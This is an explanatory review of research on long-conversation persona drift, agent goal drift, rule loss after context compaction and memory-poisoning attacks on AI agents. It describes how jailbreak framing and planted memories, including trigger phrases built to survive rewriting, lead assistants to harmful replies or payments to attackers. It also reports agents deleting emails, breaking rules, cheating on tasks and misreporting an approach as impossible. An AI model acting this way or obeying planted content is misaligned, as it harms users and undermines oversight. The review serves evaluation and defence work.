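A low position on the axis is not harmful in itself. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues assigned a model a role on the first turn and asked it a harmful question on the second. The model's position after the first turn correlated with its rate of harmful replies on the second at r = 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful replies as the demon.

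The researchers also tested how much of the drift came from the latest message. A statistical summary of that message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position on its next reply, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that position depends mainly on the most recent message. On this view, a model drifts in a therapy-like conversation because the user's messages become more emotional, and it should return to its earlier position when the messages become practical again.

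One of their examples supports this. The first message told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, but after a series of practical questions it moved back towards the assistant end. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the samples, whereas before it had consistently complied. In Salmani and Lewis's conversations, however, milder messages did not restore safety, possibly because they still served the harmful aim. The regressions do not show how much earlier turns contribute, because neither included the model's previous position alongside the latest message.

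### Holding a model near its usual character

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with activation capping, which changes the activations h at certain layers of the model whenever their projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, with v scaled to length 1. If the projection is already at or above τ, the minimum is 0 and h does not change. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v and brings the projection up to 5. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-play data, which is close to the assistant's typical value.

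On Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The reduction was measured on prompts that directly assign a harmful persona, so it provides little evidence about drift over many turns. Without capping, the three models gave harmful replies to 65 to 89 percent of these prompts, so a reduction of nearly 60 percent still leaves many harmful replies.

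The evidence on long conversations is a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the user messages with capping, Qwen answered with more caution and Llama recognised the distress. Because the user's messages were fixed, the replays cannot show how the conversation would have continued after a better reply. The method also requires access to a model's internals, and the researchers did not test it on a frontier or reasoning model.

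### When models talk to each other

If two models talk for long enough without a human, their conversation may settle into a characteristic pattern. Researchers call such a pattern an attractor, a term from mathematics for a state that a system approaches from many starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises Anthropic's report of the best-known case, in which more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic exchanges with very few words. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" state. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies, so small biases build up.

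Ko and Geiping looked for less dramatic versions in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its early replies were close to those of other models by this measure, and its later replies moved towards a region specific to that model. The same pattern appeared when the models were not assigned sides.

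Their test of whether different models' final replies form separate clusters is weaker than it looks. They divide the average squared distance between a model's replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies, and treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. All eight models in the comparison score between 1.50 and 4.08. But the average squared distance between two clusters equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of each cluster, so the score is always above 1. Two clusters with the same centre and spread would score 2. The plotted trajectories and the repeated runs, which ended in similar regions, are better evidence.

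When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano adapted easily. These results don't measure harm, but they matter for how researchers design simulated conversations. In the study by Salmani and Lewis, each model also talked to a copy of itself, so part of the decline might come from the pairing, and a different simulated user could produce a different curve. Lu and colleagues used three different models as users to guard against this.

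### Does drift continue, level off or happen suddenly?

The curves of Salmani and Lewis suggest a decline that slows but does not stop within 51 turns. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue instead that drift settles at a stable level. They measured how far a model's word probabilities, qₜ, differ from those of a reference model, pₜ, given the same conversation:

Dₜ = KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

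Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The reference model was GPT-4.1, and the tested models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B. In an eight-turn writing task, the models had to keep to a fixed format while the user asked for increasingly incompatible changes. In a second test, based on τ-bench, the models played the customers. Divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing.

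To estimate the stable level, the researchers fitted the line

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ

If b is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and the change is zero at D* = −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B in the writing task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D* was about 20.4. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a restoring force.

That interpretation is doubtful. The equation can be written as Dₜ₊₁ = a + (1 + b)·Dₜ. If b is −1, the next value does not depend on the current one, so random noise around a constant level would produce the same slope. Four of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25. The steepest, −2.44 for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders of the task, would imply swings that grow with every turn. An eight-turn conversation also contains only seven changes, so a slow decline would be hard to detect.

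Reminders reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 percent in the customer simulations and improved the ratings from an LLM judge. In the writing task, however, the estimated stable level of divergence for Llama-3.1-70B rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7. The customer simulations also raise a concern about simulated users in general, because without reminders the judge rated the customers only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 for staying faithful to their profile and goal.

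Li and colleagues describe a much more abrupt process. In their framework, STAR, an auxiliary model guides a role-play conversation of up to seven turns towards a harmful request. Full compliance ranged from 74 percent of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers also measured activity inside Llama-3-8B along a direction associated with refusing. It was 2.35 for the direct harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the role-play, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third.

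About 94 percent of that fall happened in one step, and the rest was gradual. However, that step compares a blunt request with a carefully framed one, so it shows how much framing matters and provides little evidence that a long history causes a sudden change in a model's behavior. The procedure is also designed to avoid setbacks, so its later steps are probably smoother than those of an ordinary conversation.

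### A formula for tipping points

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a formula for when such a change occurs. They published it in *Patterns* on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system*. Their 2026 preprint, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, represents good content by a vector B, bad content by a vector D and the pieces of the conversation so far by vectors P₁, P₂ and so on. The dot product of two vectors, such as P·B, measures how strongly they align. A model's attention mechanism gives more weight to earlier text that aligns with the latest text, and the next output is good or bad depending on whether the weighted mix of this text aligns better with B or with D.

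Suppose the conversation so far favours B. The model produces good content, which joins the context. If B aligns even better with D than with itself (B·D > B·B), each new piece of good content pushes the mix a little towards D. The number of good outputs before the first bad one is

n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) e^(Pᵢ·B/T) ÷ [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/T)]

rounded up, where T is a scaling constant. The top line is the initial lead of the good content, and the bottom line is how much of that lead each good output uses up.

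The preprint illustrates how earlier remarks can hasten or delay the model's switch from good to bad outputs. In its example, B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and T = 1. The user asks a question A = (0.4, −0.3), adds two remarks C and asks the question again. With C = (0.2, 0.2), the formula gives 0.14, so the model switches after one good output. With C = (−0.2, −0.2), it gives 3.3, so the model switches after four.

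The tests are much narrower than this suggests. n* counts pieces of text within a single reply, so a prediction of 4 does not mean four turns. Johnson and Huo tried three loaded questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", on six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters. The formula correctly predicted whether bad content would come immediately or later in 16 of 18 cases. Always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13, so only five cases test the prediction of a delay. A later preprint, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), adds a model with 12 billion parameters and reports 19 correct predictions out of 21. The tested models, such as GPT-2, had no safety training, so the results are weak evidence of when a current assistant's behavior would change during a long conversation.

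### Measurements that would separate the accounts

The studies are hard to compare because they measured different things over different lengths.

| Account | Study | Length | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing decline | Salmani and Lewis | 51 turns | Share of replies a classifier labels safe |
| Stable level | Dongre and colleagues | 8 turns in the writing task | Difference from GPT-4.1's word probabilities |
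| Sudden change | Li and colleagues | Up to 7 turns | Judge's score and internal refusal signal |
| Sudden change | Johnson and Huo | One reply | Whether bad content comes at once or later |

The difference between a model and GPT-4.1 can stay constant while both become less safe, so a flat difference curve is compatible with a falling safety curve. Researchers would need to apply both measurements to the same conversations and continue well beyond ten turns.

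They would also need to examine conversations individually, because the average declines smoothly even if each conversation changes suddenly at a different turn. The published averages rule out the simplest version of this idea, in which every conversation has the same chance of becoming unsafe at each turn and never recovers. The first six replies in the results of Salmani and Lewis imply a chance of about 9 to 16 percent per turn. At that rate, fewer than 1 percent of conversations would be safe by the fifty-first reply, but 15 to 44 percent were. Either some conversations return to safe replies, or some are much more resistant than others.

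Counting the switches between safe and unsafe replies in each conversation would help distinguish these possibilities. Let p be the chance that an unsafe reply follows a safe one, and r the chance that a safe reply follows an unsafe one. If both stay constant, the share of safe replies settles at r / (p + r). With p = 0.10 and r = 0.05, for example, it levels off at one third, although individual conversations keep switching. A continuing decline would require p to rise or r to fall over the conversation. A sudden switch to unsafe replies that lasts would mean that r is close to zero.

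The number of turns may also be the wrong variable to plot. In recorded conversations of 19 real users, Johnson and Huo report that the share of undesirable content so far strongly predicted whether the next reply would be undesirable, while conversation length had almost no effect. This could mean that bad replies cause more bad replies, or that some users and topics produce bad replies throughout. A researcher can separate these explanations by stopping a simulated conversation at turn 20, replacing the assistant's unsafe replies with refusals and letting it continue. Recording the internal signals at every turn would show whether they change gradually before the first unsafe reply or only when it occurs, and a monitor could give an early warning only in the first case.

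## Long tasks, scratchpads and shortened contexts

During a long task, nobody repeats the instructions, and most of the text in the context comes from the agent and its tools. The agent may break a rule because it imitates its own earlier behavior, or because the program that runs it has removed the rule from the context.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then received emails and news articles that promoted a competing goal, such as profit, but never instructed it to switch goals.

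The researchers sorted the stocks into those that fit the assigned goal and those that fit the competing one. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that fit its goal. Drift through action is

φ (run without pressure) − φ (test run)

and counts as 0 if the result is negative. An agent that invests 80 percent of its budget correctly without pressure and 60 percent with it scores 0.2. Drift through inaction measures how much more of the final portfolio remains in the wrong stocks than in the run without pressure.

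Every model drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores for action ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Some of this drift may be reasonable, since a fund manager might be expected to respond to the fund's stakeholders. A prompt that told the agent to completely ignore the competing goal reduced drift in every model.

In a harder test, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary goal for up to 64 trading quarters. It then had to notice that the fund had reached a target value, sell the high-emission stocks and return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking, and only occasionally failed to sell those it already held. Across models, drift through inaction was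 usually larger than drift through action, so a checker that looks only for forbidden purchases would miss much of the drift.

Arike and colleagues then tested possible causes. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with one long message that repeated a single token produced much less drift, so distance from the instructions alone does not explain the result. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences produced drift that grew with the number of replies replaced. The researchers conclude that agents copy patterns from their own history, as models copy harmful examples in many-shot prompts. However, an agent that copies meaningless sentences also stops calling its trading tools, which counts as maximum drift, so the test is evidence of imitation but not of the agent adopting another goal. Most of the correlations between this test and the original one were not statistically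 significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

### Taking over from an agent that drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with models from 2025. Under direct pressure, all of them kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters with almost no drift. The researchers then had each model continue for ten more quarters from the history of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually identified the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

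In a version with a temporary goal that lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones their predecessor had bought.

This failure could come from the predecessor's messages or from the portfolio it left behind. A researcher could separate these causes by giving a new agent the same portfolio without the messages. Unclear instructions also contributed. GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt did not specify that the budget included money already invested, and recovered when the prompt specified this.

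The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered after taking over. The prompt required agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while the pressure was to treat the sickest first. A low drift score therefore means that an agent obeyed its prompt, and few people would consider that good behavior in this case.

A team that passes work between agents has to decide how much of the history to include. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, finds that a complete record of commands and failed attempts reduces repeated work. But Menon and colleagues' results suggest that such a record can pass on bad habits. A short note avoids most of that risk but may weaken the rules.

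Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such notes in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In a typical task, one model correctly finds that a document needs a security approval before anyone sends it. A second model writes a handoff note, and a third chooses an action after seeing the note but not the full policy. When the note kept the original finding unchanged, the third model never took the forbidden action. When the note deferred responsibility for the approval, the third model took the forbidden action in 60.8 percent of cases. Often the note still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality.

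The experiment makes this failure more likely than it would be in many real systems, because the third model's default policy treats explicit blocks, but not caveats, as binding. Still, in one comparison, adding a label with an instruction to stop cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2 percent to zero, while adding only the missing requirement cut it to 73.4 percent. It is therefore safer to write "do not send" in a note than "approval is missing".

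In another comparison, prompting the agent to check for authorization cut forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 percent, but the notes didn't change. A tester who looked only at the final action would conclude that the handoff worked, even though the next agent might receive the same defective note without the prompt.

### Decisions that exist only in the scratchpad

An agent can lose its reasons even when it continues its own work. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) examined a session in which a user asked a coding agent to fix stray line breaks in text copied with the mouse. The agent found a way to intercept the copying and wrote in its reasoning that it would use it. After compaction removed that reasoning, the agent built a workaround instead and told the user that the original approach was impossible.

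The researchers saved the session just before compaction and restarted it many times from that point, changing only the compaction method. They counted how often the agent carried out its original decision.

| Treatment of the history | Runs that kept the decision |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| The researchers' own method, with a tool for searching the old history | 24 of 35 |
| The same method, with the old reasoning unavailable | 40 of 70 |
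| Summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| Shortened digest made by fixed rules | 12 of 35 |

The researchers' method keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible text word for word, and a short record of each tool call. It worked fairly well even without the agent's reasoning, probably because the agent could infer its plan from what it had said and done. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, and the judges did not know which method had produced which code. But all the runs come from one session, and the decision was about how to build something. An agent may be less able to infer a prohibition from its past actions, since a history with no deletions looks the same whether or not deletion was forbidden.

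Other tests of scratchpads give mixed results. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, removing old reasoning before each summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on a test of reproducing research papers from 0.59 to 0.43, but did not lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. Saving the full old context to a file that the agent could reread didn't improve any model's performance. Arike and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although most of the differences were not significant. This may be because that history contained more reminders of the goal.

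Rereading a plan can also preserve a mistake. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, reports that once an early decision about a purchase order was in the plan, later evidence often did not lead to a full correction. A tester could check for this by changing only one line in an agent's history, such as a note that says "ask before paying", to "payment approved". If the agent then pays without asking, it has followed its notes over the user's message. Visible reasoning does not record everything a model computes, so rules about the scratchpad cannot cover everything that leads to an action.

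### How many rules survive compaction

The same benchmark study also measured how many rules agents kept in their summaries. In one task, agents had to rebuild a program and were forbidden to copy it, use the internet or wrap the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarisation prompt asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary on average, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Some of the rise in omissions between the first and thirtieth summaries may reflect which models were still being counted, because the GPT models dropped the most rules and also had many compactions per run.

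The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the lost rules do not explain it. The researchers suggest that cheating could instead cause the rules to be lost, because an agent that is already cheating has little reason to restate them.

Results were better in 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code, where 81 percent of 269 user constraints survived the next compaction. But instructions about what not to do or touch were lost 36.8 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent for descriptions of what to build. An agent that loses a feature request may be able to recover it from the code it has already written, but that code is unlikely to contain an instruction such as "do not touch the payment module".

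Wang and colleagues report a much lower figure: on average, only 17 percent of the constraints they inserted into long histories, mostly of 100,000 tokens, survived summarisation. The difference is partly explained by their chat histories, each of which joined about 128 separate conversations. A summariser could easily treat an instruction from the first conversation as obsolete, even when it included the words "for the rest of this session". But survival was also low in the other settings, and no summariser kept more than 28.6 percent of the constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

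Constraints survived more often when they came late in the history, when the user called them important, and when the history was short. A more reliable solution was to have a small model read each user message and keep a separate list of constraints, which the program added to every summary. This list contained over 90 percent of the constraints. On questions with two possible answers, adding it raised the share of compliant answers from about 54 percent, barely better than guessing, to between 93 and 96 percent.

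### When a missing rule leads to a violation

An agent might follow a rule that its summary omits, or break one that the summary contains. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, when a message such as "continue" arrived, agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. Going by the published totals, this happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction and in 2 of the 25 where it had kept it.

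But the experiment had no control sessions that received the same "continue" message with the full history, so it can't rule out that the agent would sometimes have misread that message as permission even without compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions where the instruction was restated after compaction. Some summaries had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete emails, and restoring one sentence may not fully correct that.

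*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) includes this control. Seven models received company rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would require breaking one of them. With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After compaction, they broke a rule in 30 percent of runs. In a further test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when it was put back. Since nothing else in the summary changed, this is strong evidence that the missing rule caused the violations.

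Rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model used it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction also had a much larger effect on arbitrary company rules than on requests that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. The 500-euro limit is an arbitrary company rule of this kind.

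Chen's summaries were deliberately short and the histories were only a few thousand tokens long, so the 30 percent figure is not an estimate for deployed agents. Tripling or quadrupling the space for the summary would probably lower it. When Chen raised the summary limit from 15 to 300 words, violations fell from 28 to 7 percent.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, suggest that rewriting a history loses constraints while only shortening it does not. They cite evidence that agents solve as many coding problems when old tool results are replaced with placeholders as when a model summarises the history. But this measures task success rather than whether constraints hold, and placeholders leave the user's messages intact. When Chen kept only the most recent messages, without rewriting them, violations rose to 38 percent, the worst result of the four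 methods. Keeping the oldest message as well reduced violations to zero. The deciding factor seems to be whether the message containing the rule is kept.

Agents can violate instructions even when they have the full history. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a system file although an early instruction not to modify such files was still in its context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models formatting rules and let the conversation grow without compaction. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 percent of runs at turn 5 but only 20 percent at turn 25. It always included a required incident number.

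The detailed results are less uniform than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions fade and requirements persist. Three of Mistral's five prohibitions hardly weakened, and Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing tag. The final request, for a detailed incident report, also makes bullet points more likely. The study does show why a compaction test needs a run with the full context. Without one, a tester might blame compaction for a violation that would have happened anyway.

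### A test for the spending limit

Suppose a tester wants to know whether compaction makes the assistant break its 500-euro limit. The user states the limit at step 1 and asks the assistant to pay a long list of suppliers. Every invoice before step 250 is below the limit. At step 200 the tester forces compaction, and at step 250 the assistant receives an invoice for 620 euros, which it should ask the user about before paying. The task has to fit in the model's context window so that the same model can also finish it without compaction.

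The tester saves the complete state just before step 200, including files and account balances, and starts every run from that copy. There are four versions:

| Version | Context after step 200 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | The whole history | Shows how often the assistant breaks the limit without compaction |
| Compaction | A summary | Shows the total effect of compaction |
| Limit restored | A summary plus the user's exact words | Shows whether the missing limit causes the violations |
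| No limit | The whole history, with every mention of the limit removed | Shows how often the assistant would pay if no rule existed |

The last version guards against an uninformative test. If the assistant asks about every large invoice anyway, it will appear to follow the limit even after losing it. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure called effective retention:

(compliance after compaction − compliance with no limit) ÷ (compliance with the limit restored − compliance with no limit)

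Suppose the assistant asks before paying in 70 percent of runs after compaction, 10 percent with no limit, and 95 percent with the limit restored. The result is (70 − 10) ÷ (95 − 10), or about 0.71, so compaction removed about 29 percent of the effect the limit could have had. A low rate of asking with the limit restored would suggest that the summary damaged something else, such as the task description.

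A program can score the payments with the formula for the limit rule, □(over → ¬(¬lift S set)), applied to the full trace. The tester should also record whether each summary contains the limit. If the trace includes the summaries, this becomes a rule of its own:

□((compact ∧ (¬lift S set)) → ○listed)

If compaction happens while a limit is in force, the next entry in the trace, which is the new summary, must list that limit. Checking this rule can reveal a defective summary 50 steps before any forbidden payment. A program can search the summary for the number 500, but a person or a model has to judge whether "keep payments modest" still expresses the limit. Shah and Kathrotia recommend logging which constraints each compaction keeps or drops, with a link to the full transcript.

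Each run needs a new summary, because a hundred runs from one summary would mostly test that summary. The tester should also turn off persistent memory, because it can fail in its own ways, and note whether the assistant recovers the limit from a file. Woolford and Suzuki planned 35 runs per method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40 and 70 percent, and smaller differences require more runs.

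Three variations are worth adding. In one, the user lifts the limit at step 150, so the 620-euro payment is allowed. A summary that records the limit but not its removal would make the assistant refuse a legitimate payment. Another adds more compactions before the large invoice, since Chen found that violations rose from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds. A third puts the limit in the standing instructions instead of a user message. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that Codex reinserts its initial context after compaction, so a limit stored there might survive when one in a chat message does not.

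## Experiments that corrupt an agent's persistent memory

Compaction can remove a genuine instruction from an agent's context. Persistent memory adds a different risk, because a false statement stored in one session can change what the agent does in a later one, long after the original text has left the context. Researchers call this memory poisoning when someone does it deliberately. The attacker has to reach the agent only once, so all new messages may come from honest users by the time any harm occurs.

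### From a web page to a payment

In MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the operation ρ searches the memory before each session and the operation U updates it afterwards. Mₜ is the memory after session t. The attacker only adds one piece of text to one tool result, leaving the user's requests, the later tool results and the memory software unchanged.

Suppose the assistant with three rules reads the stranger's web page in session 1 and in session 20 receives the request to pay the supplier.

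- After session 1, the trace τ₁ contains the false account number, and the write U copies it into M₁ as a fact about the supplier.
- In sessions 2 to 19, the user asks about other things. Each write may reword the entry, merge it with the supplier's phone number or delete it.
- Before session 20, ρ searches M₁₉ for material about the supplier and returns the entry. The assistant pays the stranger.

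The attack fails if the memory never stores the number, if the search does not return it, or if the assistant ignores it. If a tester follows the same runs through all three stages,

P(paid) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | retrieved)

If 90 of 100 runs store the number, 60 of those 90 retrieve it, and 30 of those 60 end in a payment to the stranger, the overall rate is 0.90 × 0.67 × 0.50 = 0.30. Published rates are easy to confuse because "attack success rate" means the rate of storage in some papers and the rate of harmful action in others.

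### What the attacker can reach

AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, assumes the attacker can write directly to the memory store. Most stores find entries by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returning the entries whose embeddings are closest to the query's. AgentPoison searches for a short trigger phrase that makes any query containing it retrieve the attacker's entries.

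In MINJA, the attacker uses only ordinary queries to lead the agent through reasoning steps, which the agent then saves as its own experience. This is realistic for an agent that a whole team shares. For a personal assistant, the attacker would need the user's login, as Torres, Shrestha and Misra point out in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026).

Other attackers corrupt the agent's memory through content the agent reads with its tools, such as emails, shared documents and web pages. Most of the 2026 studies examine this route, because personal assistants have to read text from strangers to be useful.

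The older attacks also assume that memory keeps text more or less as it arrived. In many newer systems, a language model extracts the facts that seem worth keeping and rewords them. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is an attack on this kind of selective memory, and is unrelated to another 2026 paper with the same name. Wang, Yang and colleagues gave a personal, a medical and a financial agent 2,000 harmless memories each, planted one false memory, and measured how often the agents followed it. They also reran MINJA and a version of AgentPoison adapted to work through conversation. The ranges cover all three agents.

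| Attack | Store that keeps text unchanged | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 43–72% | 6–31% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| MINJA | 6–45% | 11–26% | 1–3% | 3–14% |
| The new attack | 92–99% | 89–90% | 77–83% | 91–95% |

Selective memory mostly defeated the older attacks, although it wasn't designed to. The extraction step dropped the trigger as noise, stored it apart from the false content, or reworded it so that later queries no longer matched. The new attack puts the trigger and the false content in one coherent statement and makes the trigger resemble a proper name, which rewriting usually preserves.

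These rates count only queries that contain the trigger, so the attacker also needs a way to present the trigger to the agent again. An attacker who plants the false account number doesn't need to do this, because the user's own request names the supplier.

### Stored, retrieved and acted on

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) study what they call sleeper memory poisoning in *Hidden in Memory*. A document causes an assistant to save a false memory about its user, and the memory has no effect until a relevant request arrives. The researchers paired documents with 700 false memories, 500 about how the assistant should reply and 200 about actions, such as how to handle files. In one experiment, they measured whether the assistant saved the false memories. In another, they placed false memories among harmless ones and measured whether the assistant retrieved and used the false ones in a new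 conversation. The table gives the results for memories about actions when the later request was on a related topic.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

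The paper's introduction describes 60 to 89 percent as a retrieval rate, but in the results it is the share of retrieved false memories that the models acted on. When the later request was about an unrelated topic, the system retrieved the false memory 13 to 18 percent of the time, and the models acted on it in 6 to 17 percent of those cases. Such an attack may therefore go unnoticed for weeks and then take effect when the user mentions the supplier.

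Multiplying across the rows does not give a reliable end-to-end rate. For GPT-5.4 the product is 79 percent, but the end-to-end rates that Pulipaka and colleagues report on related requests range from 3 to 66 percent across models.

The models differed most at the first stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64 percent of the false memories about how to reply but rarely saved those about actions. Once action memories were in its context, however, it acted on most of them. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in Claude Opus 4.6. Their attack succeeded 88 percent of the time when separate software selected what to save, but only 12 percent when Claude selected it inside Hermes, an open-source agent. But all six models in the sleeper study stored fewer false memories when a separate program did the writing, so letting a model write its own memories isn't safer in general.

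The agent's design can matter as much as the model. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in Hermes and in OpenClaw, another open-source agent. They distinguish four ways for content to enter memory: an explicit instruction to remember it, a standing policy of saving useful information, a summary written at compaction, and a reusable procedure made from a finished task. Hermes stored 67 percent of the attacks, and 65 percent of the stored ones influenced a later session. OpenClaw stored 34 percent, and 17 percent of those influenced a later session. When the two rates are combined for each type of attack and then averaged, about 43 percent of attacks on Hermes and 5 percent of attacks on OpenClaw were both stored and influential later.

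Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to two features that make Hermes more useful on long tasks. Hermes saves information more readily, and it loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw checks its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The gap was widest for false information with no instruction attached, such as the stranger's account number. Hermes stored 64.5 percent of these items and OpenClaw stored 8.3 percent.

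Torres and colleagues tested an office assistant that receives emails and calendar invitations. They combined five memory designs with four models, loaded each combination with a simulated working week, and ran 16 attack scenarios five times each. About 98 percent of the attacks entered memory, and about 60 percent changed a later action. ExpeL, which stores past action plans as examples, was the least affected by false memories but followed ordinary injected commands in 92 percent of tests. MemoryOS with Llama 3.1 8B acted on fewer attacks, but only because it often failed to carry out the task.

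### Effects across many sessions

MemoryDojo shows how long a single exposure can keep affecting an agent. Its 155 sequences of sessions use tasks from office work, travel, banking and Slack. The table covers 93 sequences, each with 3 to 35 sessions in just one of these areas. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers had refined the attack text for each memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions that acted on it | Runs with at least one later harmful action |
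|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Storage alone is a poor measure of risk. Graphiti stored the false text every time but retrieved it in fewer than a third of later sessions. In one case that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti kept the full text of the session, but its search returned only short facts that omitted the attack.

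A test that ended with the first session would have missed much of the harm. With A-MEM, the agent obeyed the text immediately in 19 percent of runs, but later acted on it at least once in 71 percent. The later figure is higher partly because each run contains many later sessions, each of which is another chance to fail. But the rate per later session was 44 percent, which is still more than twice the immediate rate.

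False entries also multiply, because when an agent acts on one, the record of that session contains the harmful action, which the next write may save as a new memory. With A-MEM, 63 percent of the sessions that retrieved the false text retrieved at least one such copy, so deleting the original entry would not have been enough to remove the false text. Several entries that agree may also make a false instruction look like an established practice.

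In sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed the four areas, the attack weakened in four of the five systems as more sessions passed. Letta still acted on the false text in about 15 percent of sessions after more than 30 sessions, because it always keeps a core part of its memory in context. The result reversed when the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56 to 8 percent, and it never acted on the false text. Memora acted on it in only 5 percent of later sessions, but did so at least once in 45 percent of runs. An evaluator who starts with an empty memory could therefore choose the wrong system.

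### Harm assembled from several entries

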